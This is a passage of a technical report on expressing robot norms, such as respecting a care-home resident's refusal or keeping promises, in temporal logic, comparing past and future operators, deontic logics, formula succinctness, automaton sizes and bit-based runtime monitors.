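The trace in the table fails this test at step 4. Rules written as logic are also easier to verify than assignments scattered through ordinary code. Shams and colleagues prove that their program's answers correspond exactly to the plans their formal model allows. But a proof like this can't reveal that the designer chose the wrong event to end a prohibition, because the model would contain the same mistake.

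### Exceptions and conflicts

Past operators don't help with some other parts of a norm, which rule bases often handle better. For example, the robot has made conflicting promises to the resident and the nurse about coffee. If the norms for both promises are formulas that must hold at every step, then no action satisfies both once the coffee is due and neither person has released the robot. The formulas don't determine which promise the robot should break.

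Shams and colleagues deal with conflicts by giving each goal a value and each norm a penalty for breaking it. Setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18 units, and building a shelter too soon after a shock carries a penalty of 5. The program would break the norm and build the camp if every plan that obeyed the norms was worth less than 13. Scheutz and Little describe earlier work that expressed norms in temporal logic and added a weight to each. When the norms conflicted, the agent minimised the total weight of those it violated, suspending as few as possible for as short a time as possible.

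When a norm is written as a formula, the designer also has to write each exception into it, as with `emergency` in the consent norm. In a rule base, the designer can leave the general rule unchanged and add a separate rule that overrides it.

### Rules with conditions about the past

A designer can have both. Cabalar, Diéguez and colleagues (2023), in *Past-present temporal programs over finite traces*, study answer-set programs in which the condition of a rule may use past operators, while its conclusion concerns only the present. In their example, a target is dead if someone shoots and the condition `¬unload S load` is true, which means that nobody has unloaded the gun since somebody loaded it. For the walk, two rules might be

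`forbidden_ask ← Y (¬reopen S refuse) ∧ ¬exception`

`exception ← nurse_request`

The arrow points from the condition to the conclusion. In this kind of program, `¬exception` is true unless some rule makes `exception` true, so the prohibition applies by default. The designer can add another exception by writing another rule for `exception`, without changing the prohibition.

Separate rules cover the first step, all later steps and the last step. Conclusions about one step never depend on later steps, which suits solvers that build a trace one step at a time. Cabalar and colleagues show how to translate a program into temporal logic on finite traces. They first replace all the rules for a name with a single formula, which makes the name true exactly when at least one of its rules has a true condition.

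This translation, called completion, fails if rules support each other in a circle. Suppose one rule makes the walk a closed subject if asking about it is forbidden, and another forbids asking about closed subjects. The completed formulas then allow both conclusions to be true even if the resident has never refused anything. Cabalar and colleagues add "loop formulas", which require at least one conclusion in such a circle to have support from outside it. They prove that the completed formulas and loop formulas together yield exactly the traces the program allows. Circles can only arise within a single step, since what happened earlier can't depend on a conclusion about the present. *Temporal Answer Set Programming on Finite Traces* (2018) describes rules whose conclusions may also concern the future, so a promise could lead to the conclusion `F (kept ∨ released)`.

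In these programs, `forbidden_ask` is an ordinary name, and the logic doesn't connect it with violations or permissions. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) provide that connection with a logic called DeoTEL in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*. DeoTEL has operators for obligation and prohibition, and it distinguishes explicit permission from the absence of a prohibition.

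DeoTEL has no past operators. It carries a norm forward with a device called a repeater, which has a content, such as "asking is forbidden", and a set of stopping conditions. For the refused walk it would work as follows:

1. A refusal starts the repeater.
2. At every step at which the repeater is in force, asking is forbidden.
3. The repeater continues to the next step unless a stopping condition is true now, or another rule cancels it at the next step.

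If a reopening ends the prohibition, asking is forbidden from the step of the refusal through the step of the reopening. This is too strict in both of the earlier cases where events share a step, when the first question is refused in the step it is asked and when a question follows a reopening within the same step. A designer can correct the repeater by starting it one step after the refusal, unless the resident reopens the subject at that step, and by letting a reopening cancel it.

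A repeater is therefore a flag with explicit rules for starting, stopping and cancelling it, and the designer can still get those rules wrong. DeoTEL adds a treatment of what norms require and how they interact. Soldà and colleagues give the example of a quarantine in which someone who tests positive must stay until a negative test, and must report the quarantine before then. An emergency can create a permission to leave, which overrides a default version of the duty to stay. Breaking quarantine creates a duty to pay a fine by the end of the month, and the end of a lockdown cancels the duties to stay and to report.

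The norms in the example can also conflict. A person who is breaking quarantine is forbidden to report that she is in it. If the deadline for her report arrives while she is out, reporting is both obligatory and forbidden. Standard deontic logic, a logic of obligation, treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL allows the conflict as long as the trace settles whether she reports, because she has then violated one of the two norms.

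DeoTEL is expressive, but deciding whether a set of its formulas has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Soldà and colleagues identify a restricted version that needs only polynomial memory and is sufficient for all their examples. They leave an implementation to future work. DeoTEL has a logic of obligation but no conditions about the past. Past-present programs support such conditions but lack a logic of obligation, so a designer who wanted both would have to combine the two.

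### Whether temporal logic can express norms

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that linear temporal logic, the standard logic of future operators, might be unsuitable for norms altogether. He points out that people can violate a norm without breaking the system it belongs to, and can sometimes make up for the violation afterwards. His example is a fictional privacy act based on Australian law:

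- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes up for the illegal collection.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information. Destroying it makes up for collecting it, but the organisation was never permitted to collect the personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

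He then translates the act into temporal logic, with `G` for prohibitions and `F` for permissions. The prohibition on medical information becomes `G ¬personal → G ¬medical`. But the organisation did collect personal information, so `G ¬personal` is false at that step and the whole formula is true, whatever the organisation does with medical information. The other formulas are also true, so according to the translation, the organisation has complied with the act.

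Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. To be permitted to do something is not the same as to do it eventually, and `F` expresses only the latter. They drop the operators for permission and sort whole traces into three classes. In slightly simplified form, with `order` for a court order, their formulas are:

| Class | Formula |
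|---|---|
| Compliant | `G (order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))` |
| Weakly compliant | `F (¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G ((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroyed) ∧ G (¬order → ¬medical)` |
| Violating | `F (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)))` |

Every trace belongs to exactly one class, and the organisation's trace is in the last, as the lawyers said it should be.

This refutes the claim that temporal logic can't represent the act. Governatori had claimed less, acknowledging that he had only shown one particular formalisation to fail. The reply doesn't remove his other objection, that somebody has to work out which conduct is legal before writing formulas like these. Alechina and colleagues replaced "unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information" with "unless there is a court order", because in this act a court order is the only ground for permission. If an amendment made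 a person's consent a second ground, the drafter would have to revise all three formulas, while a rule base with explicit permissions would need one new rule. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) raises the same concern about errors in translation by hand, and considers linear temporal logic better suited to simple safety constraints than to legal or ethical norms.

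The dispute is about how to represent obligations and permissions, and neither side uses past operators, but the act does contain conditions about the past. Both papers treat the court order as an atomic proposition, true or false at each step. Since a court issues an order once and may later revoke it, a natural definition is `¬revoke S issue`, which means that the order was issued and has not been revoked since. Similarly, `¬destroyed S (personal ∧ ¬order)` is true while the organisation has yet to destroy what it collected illegally, and a rule could attach a duty to that condition. Governatori's argument does not count against either formula, because neither represents an obligation or a permission.

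A past formula can't settle every question about whether the robot may suggest a walk. `Y (¬reopen S refuse)` is false if the resident has never refused, and also if she refused and later asked to go out. The refusal norm allows the robot to suggest a walk in both cases. Suppose the care home also has a rule against suggesting walks after dark. Her request might count as a permission that overrides this rule, whereas the absence of a refusal would not. The robot can use `O reopen` to check whether she has made a request, but the designer still needs a rule about permissions to determine whether the request overrides the ban.

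## What past operators add to formulas about the future

Flags are one way to do without past operators. Another is to write the norm as a requirement on what happens after the refusal or the promise. For the strictest refusal norm, `G (ask → ¬Y O refuse)`, a future-only formula is

`G (refuse → X G ¬ask)`

The past formula applies when the robot asks and requires that there was no earlier refusal. The future formula applies when a refusal occurs and requires the robot not to ask from the next step on. A trace violates each formula exactly when it contains a refusal and, at some later step, a question.

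The temporary version, `G (ask → ¬Y (¬reopen S refuse))`, also has a future-only equivalent:

`G (refuse → X (reopen R ¬ask))`

Here release keeps `¬ask` in force up to and including the step at which the resident reopens the subject. Weak until, as in `G (refuse → X (¬ask W reopen))`, reads more like English, but it keeps `¬ask` in force only until the step before the reopening. The robot may therefore ask at the reopening step itself, one step earlier than release allows.

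| Step | Event | May the robot ask under `R`? | May the robot ask under `W`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `refuse` | yes | yes |
| 1 | none | no | no |
| 2 | `reopen` | no | yes |
| 3 | none | yes | yes |

The version with `W` is equivalent to a past-time formula given earlier, `G (ask → (reopen ∨ ¬Y (¬reopen S refuse)))`, which gave the sensible verdict when a question occurred in the same step as a refusal or a reopening.

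These future formulas must be changed if the trace can end. Suppose the resident refuses at the last step. `X G ¬ask` is false there because no next step exists, so the robot violates the norm without asking anything. De Giacomo and colleagues define a weak next operator, written `Xw` here, which is true if there is no next step or if the formula after it is true at the next step. With `Xw` in place of `X`, the equivalences also hold on finite traces.

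Some translations are shorter than the original. Markey, in *Past is for Free*, considers a system that may grant something only if somebody has requested it, which is `G (grant → O request)`. His future-only version is `¬(¬request U (grant ∧ ¬request))`, and this simplifies to `¬grant W request`. The promise norm comes out more awkwardly:

`G (promised → (¬due ∧ X (¬due W (kept ∨ released))))`

Read literally, this formula forbids the deadline from arriving before the robot has delivered the water. The robot controls the delivery but not the time, so a designer has to think for a moment to see that the formula expresses the same norm as `G (due → ¬(¬(kept ∨ released) S promised))`.

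The norm about bus tickets is harder still. A correct future-only version is

`(buy_ticket R ¬take_bus) ∧ G (take_bus → (buy_ticket ∨ Xw (buy_ticket R ¬take_bus)))`

The part before `∧` rules out any ride up to and including the step of the first purchase. The rest applies the same restriction after every ride, unless the passenger bought her next ticket during that ride. De Giacomo and colleagues' printed version lacks the first `¬`, so it would require the passenger to ride from the first step. It also uses the ordinary `X`, so a trace that ends with the passenger on the bus violates it. Slips like these are easy to make and hard to spot in a formula so unlike the English.

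### Equivalent at the first step

These pairs illustrate a general result. Kamp's theorem and later work by Dov Gabbay imply that every formula with past and future operators has a future-only equivalent, so past operators add no expressive power. Laroussinie and colleagues point out that "equivalent" here means only that the two formulas have the same truth value at step 0 of every trace. They may differ at later steps.

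Gabbay's proof shows where the restriction comes from. He first rewrites the formula as a combination of parts that each use only past operators or only future operators. This rewriting preserves the truth value at every step. Step 0 has no earlier steps, so `Y p` is false there, and `O p`, `H p` and `p S q` reduce to `p`, `p` and `q` respectively. These substitutions remove every past operator, but they are correct only at step 0.

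Markey gives the example of `p S q` and `q`, which always agree at the first step but can differ at later ones. On the afternoon in the care home, `tv_on S refuse_walk` and `refuse_walk` are both false at step 0, but at step 4 only `tv_on S refuse_walk` is true.

A designer who checks a whole trace from its beginning can ignore this restriction, but a robot at step 4 can't, because it needs to know which norms apply now. A future-only formula evaluated at step 4 depends only on step 4 and later steps, so it has the same value whether or not the resident refused at step 3. If the two afternoons that ended with the same names, one with a refusal and one without, also continue in the same way, no future-only formula evaluated at their last common row can distinguish them, but `¬reopen S refuse` can.

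The robot can get round this by treating its history as a complete finite trace and evaluating the formula from step 0. In that setting,

`F (refuse ∧ Xw G ¬reopen)`

is true exactly when a refusal stands at the end of the history. The robot would have to evaluate it again at every step, since each new step makes a new finite trace with a new end. Alternatively, it could start from the norm `G (refuse → X (reopen R ¬ask))` and note at each refusal that `reopen R ¬ask` is now in force. But then it is keeping a record of the past after all, and the formula doesn't describe that record.

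Two formulas that agree at step 0 are also not always interchangeable inside a larger formula. For example, `refuse` and `¬reopen S refuse` have the same value at step 0, but `G (ask → ¬Y refuse)` forbids a question only at the step right after a refusal, while `G (ask → ¬Y (¬reopen S refuse))` forbids questions after a refusal until the resident reopens the subject.

### One form for all safety norms

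Past operators give many norms the same form. A norm is a safety norm if every violation, such as a forbidden question or a missed deadline, becomes apparent after finitely many steps. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) relies on a theorem that every safety norm expressible in temporal logic can be written as `G α`, where `α` is a pure-past formula. The refusal, consent, turn-taking and promise norms in the earlier sections all have this form. To follow such a norm, a robot only has to check at each step whether `α` is true of its history so far.

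Past operators can even add expressive power when the future ones are restricted. Extended Bounded Response LTL is a limited logic for safety norms, designed so that a computer can efficiently construct a controller from a formula. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* proves that this logic can express every safety norm that full temporal logic can, but cannot express some of them without its past operators.

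### A norm of equal treatment

Even where both kinds of formula can express a norm, one may need far more symbols. Suppose a robot at the door of the care home lets visitors in or sends them to the front desk. Each step is one visitor. The manager wants anyone who matches the first visitor on certain features to get the same answer as the first visitor did. With two features, `relative` and `badge`, and with `start` as shorthand for `¬Y true`, the norm is

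`G (((relative ↔ O (start ∧ relative)) ∧ (badge ↔ O (start ∧ badge))) → (admit ↔ O (start ∧ admit)))`

`start` is true only at step 0, so `O (start ∧ relative)` is true exactly when the first visitor was a relative. The left side of the arrow compares the present visitor with the first one, feature by feature, and the right side compares the answers. Each feature adds a comparison of the same length, so the formula grows linearly with the number of features, *n*.

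A future-only formula has no way to refer back to the first visitor from a later step. It can instead go through every kind of first visitor there might have been, with clauses such as

`(relative ∧ badge ∧ admit) → G ((relative ∧ badge) → admit)`

Each combination of features and answer has its own clause, so two features give 8 clauses, ten give 2,048 and twenty give more than two million.

Could a cleverer designer find a short future-only formula? Laroussinie and colleagues proved in 2002 that this is impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

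1. Suppose some future-only formula `φ` is equivalent to the norm at step 0.
2. Put `G` in front of it. At each step, `φ` ignores everything earlier, so it treats the visitor at that step as the first. `G φ` therefore requires any two visitors with the same features to get the same answer, whoever came first.
3. Consider an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the trace step by step, and let it check this stronger norm. It has to remember which answer each kind of visitor got. There are 2ⁿ kinds of visitor, so the automaton needs a number of states of at least the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ.
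4. The number of states that a formula requires is at most exponential in its length. `G φ` must therefore have a length of at least the order of 2ⁿ, and `φ` is only one symbol shorter.

Putting another `G` in front of the past formula does not change its meaning, because `start` still refers to step 0.

This was the first direct proof of such a gap, which several researchers had conjectured. Laroussinie and colleagues add that abbreviations don't close the gap, because a future-only formula has on the order of 2ⁿ different parts even if the designer writes each repeated part only once. The gap also doesn't depend on since and until, because the past formula needs only `G`, `O` and `Y`.

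The norm in step 2 of the proof requires the robot to give any two similar visitors the same answer. This is closer to what people mean by equal treatment than a comparison with whoever arrived first, but it needs a formula of exponential length even with past operators. Adding an operator meaning "from now on", which discards the earlier past, makes the formula short again, although the robot still needs far more memory than for a comparison with one visitor.

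### Gaps in both directions

*LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) compares pure-past formulas evaluated at the last step of a finite trace with future-only formulas evaluated at the first. The two kinds express exactly the same conditions on finite traces, but either can be exponentially shorter than the other.

Suppose the robot looks back on the day's visitors. With past operators, a formula close to one in the paper expresses that some later visitor matched the first on every feature:

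`O (Y true ∧ (relative ↔ O (start ∧ relative)) ∧ (badge ↔ O (start ∧ badge)))`

The mirror image of this condition is that some earlier visitor matched the latest one. With `last` for `¬X true`, which is true only at the last step, a short future-only formula expresses it:

`F (X true ∧ (relative ↔ F (last ∧ relative)) ∧ (badge ↔ F (last ∧ badge)))`

To follow its own precedents, a robot would need to check whether anyone like the person at the door has been there before. A pure-past formula for this has to list the combinations of attributes, as in `relative ∧ badge ∧ Y O (relative ∧ badge)` and so on, because once `O` has moved the evaluation to an earlier visitor, no past operator can return it to the present one.

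| Condition on the day's visitors | Pure-past formula | Future-only formula |
|---|---|---|
| Some later visitor matched the first | grows in proportion to *n* | grows exponentially |
| Some earlier visitor matched the latest | grows exponentially | grows in proportion to *n* |
| Some two visitors matched | grows exponentially | grows exponentially |

The proof starts from the bottom row. If a short future-only formula existed for "some later visitor matched the first", putting `F` in front of it would give a short formula for "some two visitors matched", and negating that would give a short formula for "no two visitors matched". This is impossible, because even an automaton that may guess has to remember every visitor to recognise that no two matched, which takes a doubly exponential number of states. Artale and colleagues claim that recognising a match also takes that many states. That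 claim is too strong, since the automaton can guess which visitor will have a match, remember only her features and wait, but the error doesn't affect the theorem. The middle row follows by symmetry, because replacing every past operator with its mirror image gives a formula of the same length that is true on exactly the reversed traces.

Therefore, no general translation in either direction can always keep formulas short. The best known method, by De Giacomo and colleagues, can produce a formula triply exponential in the length of the original, and the results of Artale and colleagues show that at least one exponential is unavoidable. This growth hardly matters for promises and refusals, whose translations are only a few symbols longer or shorter than the originals, but it does matter for norms that compare people or situations across time.

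### The size of the automaton

Many robot planning methods first turn a formula into a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each state and each set of true names. The number of states is at most exponential in the length of the formula if the formula is pure-past, but can be doubly exponential if it is future-only. If the bounds for a formula of length n were exactly 2ⁿ and 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a pure-past formula of length ten would give at most 1,024 states, while the limit for a future-only formula of the same length would be a number with 309 digits.

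This is because, as Artale and colleagues put it, the past has already happened. Every past condition is settled by the time the automaton reaches a step, but a future condition may still come true in several ways, and the automaton has to track them all.

De Giacomo and colleagues describe both constructions. For a future-only formula, they build an alternating automaton, which can require several readings of the rest of the trace to succeed at once and is about as large as the formula. Converting it to a nondeterministic automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential increase. For a pure-past formula, they replace each past operator with its future counterpart, which reverses the traces the formula describes, and build the alternating automaton for the result. A theorem from 1981 then yields a deterministic automaton for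 the reverse of those traces, with only one exponential increase. The two reversals cancel out, so this automaton reads the original trace from front to back.

These bounds compare formulas of equal length. Equivalent formulas have the same smallest automaton, because it depends only on which traces satisfy them. However the designer writes the temporary refusal norm, its smallest automaton has three states: no refusal is in effect, a refusal is in effect, or the robot has violated the norm.

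For longer formulas, the difference also affects planning. If an action can have several outcomes, as when a resident may accept or refuse an offer, finding a plan that works for every outcome takes worst-case time that is exponential in the length of a pure-past goal and doubly exponential in the length of a future-only goal. The advantage disappears if every action has a single known outcome. It also disappears if the designer writes the goal with future operators and then translates it, since the translation can take more time than the smaller automaton saves.

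Whether past operators save time also depends on the formula. For the condition that some later visitor matched the first, Artale and colleagues calculate that a robot needs singly exponential time to find a strategy with past operators and triply exponential time with future ones, because the future formula is exponentially longer. For the mirror-image condition, both kinds of operator lead to doubly exponential time.

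When a designer only wants to verify a finished system, past operators do not increase the worst-case complexity. Markey notes that checking whether every possible run satisfies a formula needs polynomial memory in the worst case, with or without past operators. He also shows that, for many restricted logics, adding the past counterpart of a future operator the logic already has does not make the problem harder.

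### When a future formula is the better choice

Some norms require something to happen without fixing a deadline. `G (promised → F (kept ∨ released))` obliges the robot to eventually keep each promise or be released from it. If the trace may go on forever, no finite history violates this norm, so a formula of the form `G α` with a pure-past `α` can't express it. The robot can at most check which promises are still open. Recurring duties, such as checking the kitchen again and again (`G F kitchen`), can't be expressed in that form either.

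Future formulas also suit a norm that starts several waiting periods at once. Suppose the robot must, at some point in the day, start looking after several residents together and stay with each one until that resident's own nurse arrives. With `stay_1` and `nurse_1` for the first resident, and so on, the formula is

`F ((stay_1 U nurse_1) ∧ (stay_2 U nurse_2) ∧ (stay_3 U nurse_3))`

The known version with `F` in front of a pure-past formula lists every order in which the nurses might arrive. There are 6 orders for three residents and 3,628,800 for ten. Artale and colleagues conjecture that no version in this form is much shorter, and that safety norms have a similar problem. *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) still lists the question as open, but it proves a gap in the opposite direction for safety norms, where `G`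 with a pure-past formula can be exponentially shorter than the standard future-only form.

In practice, the choice of version also depends on who has to read the norm. A resident who says "don't ask again unless I bring it up" is describing what should follow her refusal, and the future version, `G (refuse → X (reopen R ¬ask))`, stays close to her words. A robot about to speak needs a condition it can test before it acts, which the past version provides. Since both formulas are short, a designer can state the norm in the future version and have a program check that the past version is equivalent at step 0.

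### Which operators robot systems use

Most of the robot work described so far uses future operators or none. van Riemsdijk and colleagues wrote their search-and-rescue norm with until. The Tufts University group of Scheutz and Little has combined norms in future-time logic with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In their supermarket study, the learner also compares the routes of several shoppers and derives more general obligations from what they have in common. One result is

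`F (O has(agent, basket) ∧ F O paid(agent, shopped_items))`

The `O` in this formula stands for obligation, not for the past operator "once". The formula means that at some point the shopper must have a basket, and then at some point must have paid. It preserves the order of the two obligations but leaves out the exit. In this report's notation, the norm that a shopper may leave only after paying would be `G (leave → O paid)`, where `O` means "once".

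Rules for learning agents often come from outside the agent. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority writes rules in logics for finite traces, using its own description of the world, which may differ from the agent's. The agent then learns to pursue its goals while conforming to the rules as far as possible. The paper's temporal logic has only future operators.

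More recent work also leaves out past operators. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) introduces robot specifications with next and until, and defines eventually and always from them. Its example robot surveys the kitchen periodically, goes to the meeting room right after each kitchen visit, recharges and stays within range of the wifi. The paper also covers logics with exact time limits, priorities and probabilities, but its overview of specification languages includes no past operators. Soldà and colleagues' deontic logic (2025) and Schön and colleagues' translator (2026) also lack them.

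De Giacomo and colleagues cite proposals for past-time norms by Fisher and Wooldridge (2005), Knobbout and colleagues (2016) and Alechina and colleagues (2018), all of which concern multi-agent systems. The recent robot systems covered here are a small sample, so others may well use past operators.

Conditions about the past turn up in robot rules all the same. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes through a diet and exercise programme. The rules have the form "if … then … unless … in which case …", with "after" and "within" for delays and deadlines. One of them applies during training, and each "unless" takes priority over those before it:

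- If the user is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute.
- Unless the user did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages the user.
- Unless the user has already been encouraged, in which case it asks for input on its screen.
- Unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case it announces that the session is suspended and alerts the nurse.

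"The user has already been encouraged" is a condition about the past, but the rule language treats it as a plain condition whose value another part of the system must supply. The rule doesn't specify how long an encouragement counts. If nothing resets the value, a user the robot encouraged on Monday will get the on-screen question on Tuesday without any encouragement that day. If an encouragement should count only until the next exercise begins, the designer could write the condition as `¬new_exercise S encourage`.

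## How a robot keeps track without storing its whole history

A robot can test a condition such as `¬reopen S refuse` by keeping a few true-or-false values and discarding the rows of its trace. It would get the same answers by storing the whole trace and searching it for the latest refusal each time before it speaks, but the trace grows with every step. If a step lasts five seconds, a ten-hour day has 7,200 steps, and a robot that rereads its full history at every step will read nearly 26 million rows in that day.

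### The update rules

The saving follows from the definition of since. If the step at which `q` held is the present one, `p` doesn't matter. If it is an earlier one, `p` must be true now, and `p S q` must already have been true one step ago. Therefore `p S q` is true now exactly when `q` is true now, or `p` is true now and `p S q` was true one step ago. The other operators have similar rules:

| Formula | True now exactly when | Stored value before step 0 |
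|---|---|---|
| `Y p` | `p` was true one step ago | false, for `p` |
| `O p` | `p` is true now, or `O p` was true one step ago | false, for `O p` |
| `H p` | `p` is true now, and `H p` was true one step ago | true, for `H p` |
| `p S q` | `q` is true now, or `p` is true now and `p S q` was true one step ago | false, for `p S q` |

The starting values make the rules work at step 0 without a special case. `H p` starts as true because nothing can have failed before the trace began. The values conflict only in formulas such as `Y H p`, where the robot has to store two values because `H` requires "true" at the start and `Y` requires "false".

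A monitor is a program that reads the trace step by step and reports whether a formula is true now. With these rules, it does the following at each step:

1. Read the names that are true at this step.
2. Evaluate every part of the formula, from the smallest to the largest, using the values stored at the previous step wherever a rule refers to "one step ago".
3. Report the value of the whole formula.
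4. Replace the stored values with the new ones.

This is enough because, as Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues state in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, a pure-past formula has the same value on two histories if both end with the same row and every part of the formula had the same value one step before the end of each.

This kind of monitor goes back to *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002) by Havelund and Roşu, who wanted to test Java programs at NASA. They credit an earlier tool, MaC, with already monitoring formulas about the past. MaC stored the formula as a tree, and a general-purpose program evaluated the whole tree again after each event. Havelund and Roşu instead generate a small program for each formula, an approach they began in *Synthesizing Dynamic Programming Algorithms from Linear Temporal Logic Formulae* (2001).

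Havelund and Roşu's version of "previously" differs from `Y` at the first step, where it uses the present value of `p`. They argue that a monitor may start in the middle of a run, and that the best guess is that nothing had changed before then. Suppose the robot asks about a walk at step 0 and the resident refuses within the same step. The robot complies with the refusal norm under De Giacomo and colleagues' definition but violates it under Havelund and Roşu's.

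Havelund and Roşu also add an operator that suits some promises better than *since*. The formula `[promised, kept ∨ released)` is true if the robot has made a promise and has neither kept it nor been released from it, whether in the same step or later. Unlike *since*, this operator treats a promise as closed if the robot makes and keeps it in the same step. However, if the robot delivers one glass while promising another, the operator wrongly treats the new promise as closed.

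### Two bits for two norms

The promise norm and the refusal norm need only one stored bit each. The monitor for both is short:

```
promise_open = false
refusal_stands = false

at every step:
    read the names that are true
    if ask and refusal_stands:
        report a breach of the refusal norm
    refusal_stands = refuse or (refusal_stands and not reopen)
    promise_open = promised or (promise_open and not (kept or released))
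    if due and promise_open:
        report a breach of the promise norm
```

On the eight-step trace from the care home it runs as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Step | Event | Promise bit, old → new | Refusal bit, old → new | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `promised` | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | |
| 1 | `ask` | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | old refusal bit is 0: no breach |
| 2 | `refuse` | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | |
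| 3 | none | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | |
| 4 | `reopen` | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | |
| 5 | `ask` | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | old refusal bit is 0: no breach |
| 6 | `kept` | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | |
| 7 | `due` | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | new promise bit is 0: no breach |

The new promise bit is 1 from step 0 to step 5, and the new refusal bit is 1 only at steps 2 and 3. If the robot also asks at step 3, the monitor finds an old refusal bit of 1 and reports a breach.

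The refusal check must run before the monitor updates its bits, because the refusal norm contains `Y`, but the promise check must run after the update, because its since formula has no `Y` in front of it. Running the refusal check after the update would have the same effect as leaving out the `Y`. Running the promise check before the update would make the monitor report a breach when the robot delivers the water exactly at the deadline. Testing on the eight-step trace would catch neither mistake, because no two of its events happen in the same step. A tool that generates the monitor takes the order of the checks from the formula.

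Havelund and Roşu's basic algorithm stores an old and a new value for every part of a formula. The condition in the refusal norm has eight parts and the one in the promise norm has nine, so the algorithm stores 34 bits for the two. They then observe that the monitor only needs to carry over one bit per temporal operator. The two conditions contain three temporal operators, but the `Y` and the `S` in the refusal norm both need the previous value of `¬reopen S refuse`, so they can share a bit. The `G` in front of each norm needs no bit if the monitor reports every breach when it happens. The `H` in the norm about bus tickets needs one bit, which serves the same purpose as the `always_paid` flag.

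The time per step and the storage needed to evaluate a pure-past formula grow in proportion to the formula's length, and neither depends on how long the robot has been running. This assumes a fixed set of names. Norms that cover any number of people or refer to elapsed minutes can need more memory.

Updating the bits also takes little time. Havelund and Roşu point out that most of the time goes into finding out which names are true, and they rearrange the generated code to skip tests that can't affect the result. For the care-home robot, testing a name may mean analysing speech or a gesture. `reopen` can't affect the refusal bit while no refusal stands, so the robot needs to check for a reopening only after a refusal.

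### Why the robot never lists the automaton's states

A small monitor can track a pure-past formula even when the formula's deterministic automaton has exponentially many states. Each setting of the stored bits corresponds to a state, so *m* bits can represent up to 2ᵐ states, and forty bits can represent more than a trillion. The robot stores only the current setting and calculates the next one from the update rules when needed. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, call this representation a symbolic automaton and note that a program can derive it from a pure-past formula in linear time.

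Some combinations of bit values may never occur. Suppose the robot stores one bit for `O refuse`, which it uses for the report to the night nurse, and another for `¬reopen S refuse`. The second bit can't be 1 while the first is 0, so the two bits represent only three states.

The saving applies only to tracking what has happened. Finding a strategy that satisfies a norm no matter what the residents do still takes exponential time in the worst case.

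### Rewriting a formula about the future

A robot with a future-only norm can also discard its trace. After each step, it rewrites the formula into a new one that states what the rest of the trace must satisfy. This technique, called formula progression, comes from a planning program called TLPlan. Cranefield and Winikoff, in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*, apply it to what people or software agents expect of one another. If `p` and `q` are names, the main rules are:

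- `p` becomes true or false, depending on the present step.
- `X p` becomes `p`.
- `p U q` becomes true if `q` is true now. Otherwise it stays `p U q` if `p` is true now, and becomes false if `p` isn't.

In Cranefield and Winikoff's example, a customer who has placed an order should not place another until she has paid. Her order creates the expectation `X (¬order U pay)`, which becomes `¬order U pay` after the first step. It stays in that form until she pays, and counts as fulfilled only then. Someone with the full record could see at the first step that she was going to pay, but Cranefield and Winikoff exclude such knowledge because nobody had it at the time.

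The same method works for the refusal norm in its future version, `G (refuse → X (reopen R ¬ask))`. Let `N` stand for the whole formula. On the eight-step trace, rewriting gives:

| After step | Event | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `promised` | `N` |
| 1 | `ask` | `N` |
| 2 | `refuse` | `N ∧ (reopen R ¬ask)` |
| 3 | none | `N ∧ (reopen R ¬ask)` |
| 4 | `reopen` | `N` |
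| 5 | `ask` | `N` |
| 6 | `kept` | `N` |
| 7 | `due` | `N` |

The formula contains the extra part after steps 2 and 3, exactly when the refusal bit is 1. The robot remembers the same information either way, but here it stores it as a longer formula instead of a bit. If the robot asks at step 3, the formula becomes false and stays false.

The program has to simplify the formula to keep it short. If the resident refuses twice in a row, for example, plain rewriting adds `reopen R ¬ask` twice when one copy is enough. EAGLE, a monitoring framework that handles both past and future operators, rewrites formulas this way without storing the trace. *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, by Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, gives upper bounds on its time and memory that are exponential in the size of the formula, whereas a pure-past monitor needs only linear time and memory.

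Rewriting can handle past operators too, but not with Cranefield and Winikoff's rules alone. Their rule for since turns `p S q` into `Y (p S q)`, and another step would turn that into `Y Y (p S q)`. Each step makes the formula refer further back, so the program still needs the history, and their checker works on a list of recorded states. EAGLE avoids this by updating the past parts of the formula as it goes. *Efficient monitoring of safety properties*, a later paper by Havelund and Roşu, presents both a rewriting method and a code generator for norms of the form `G α`, where `α` is about the past.

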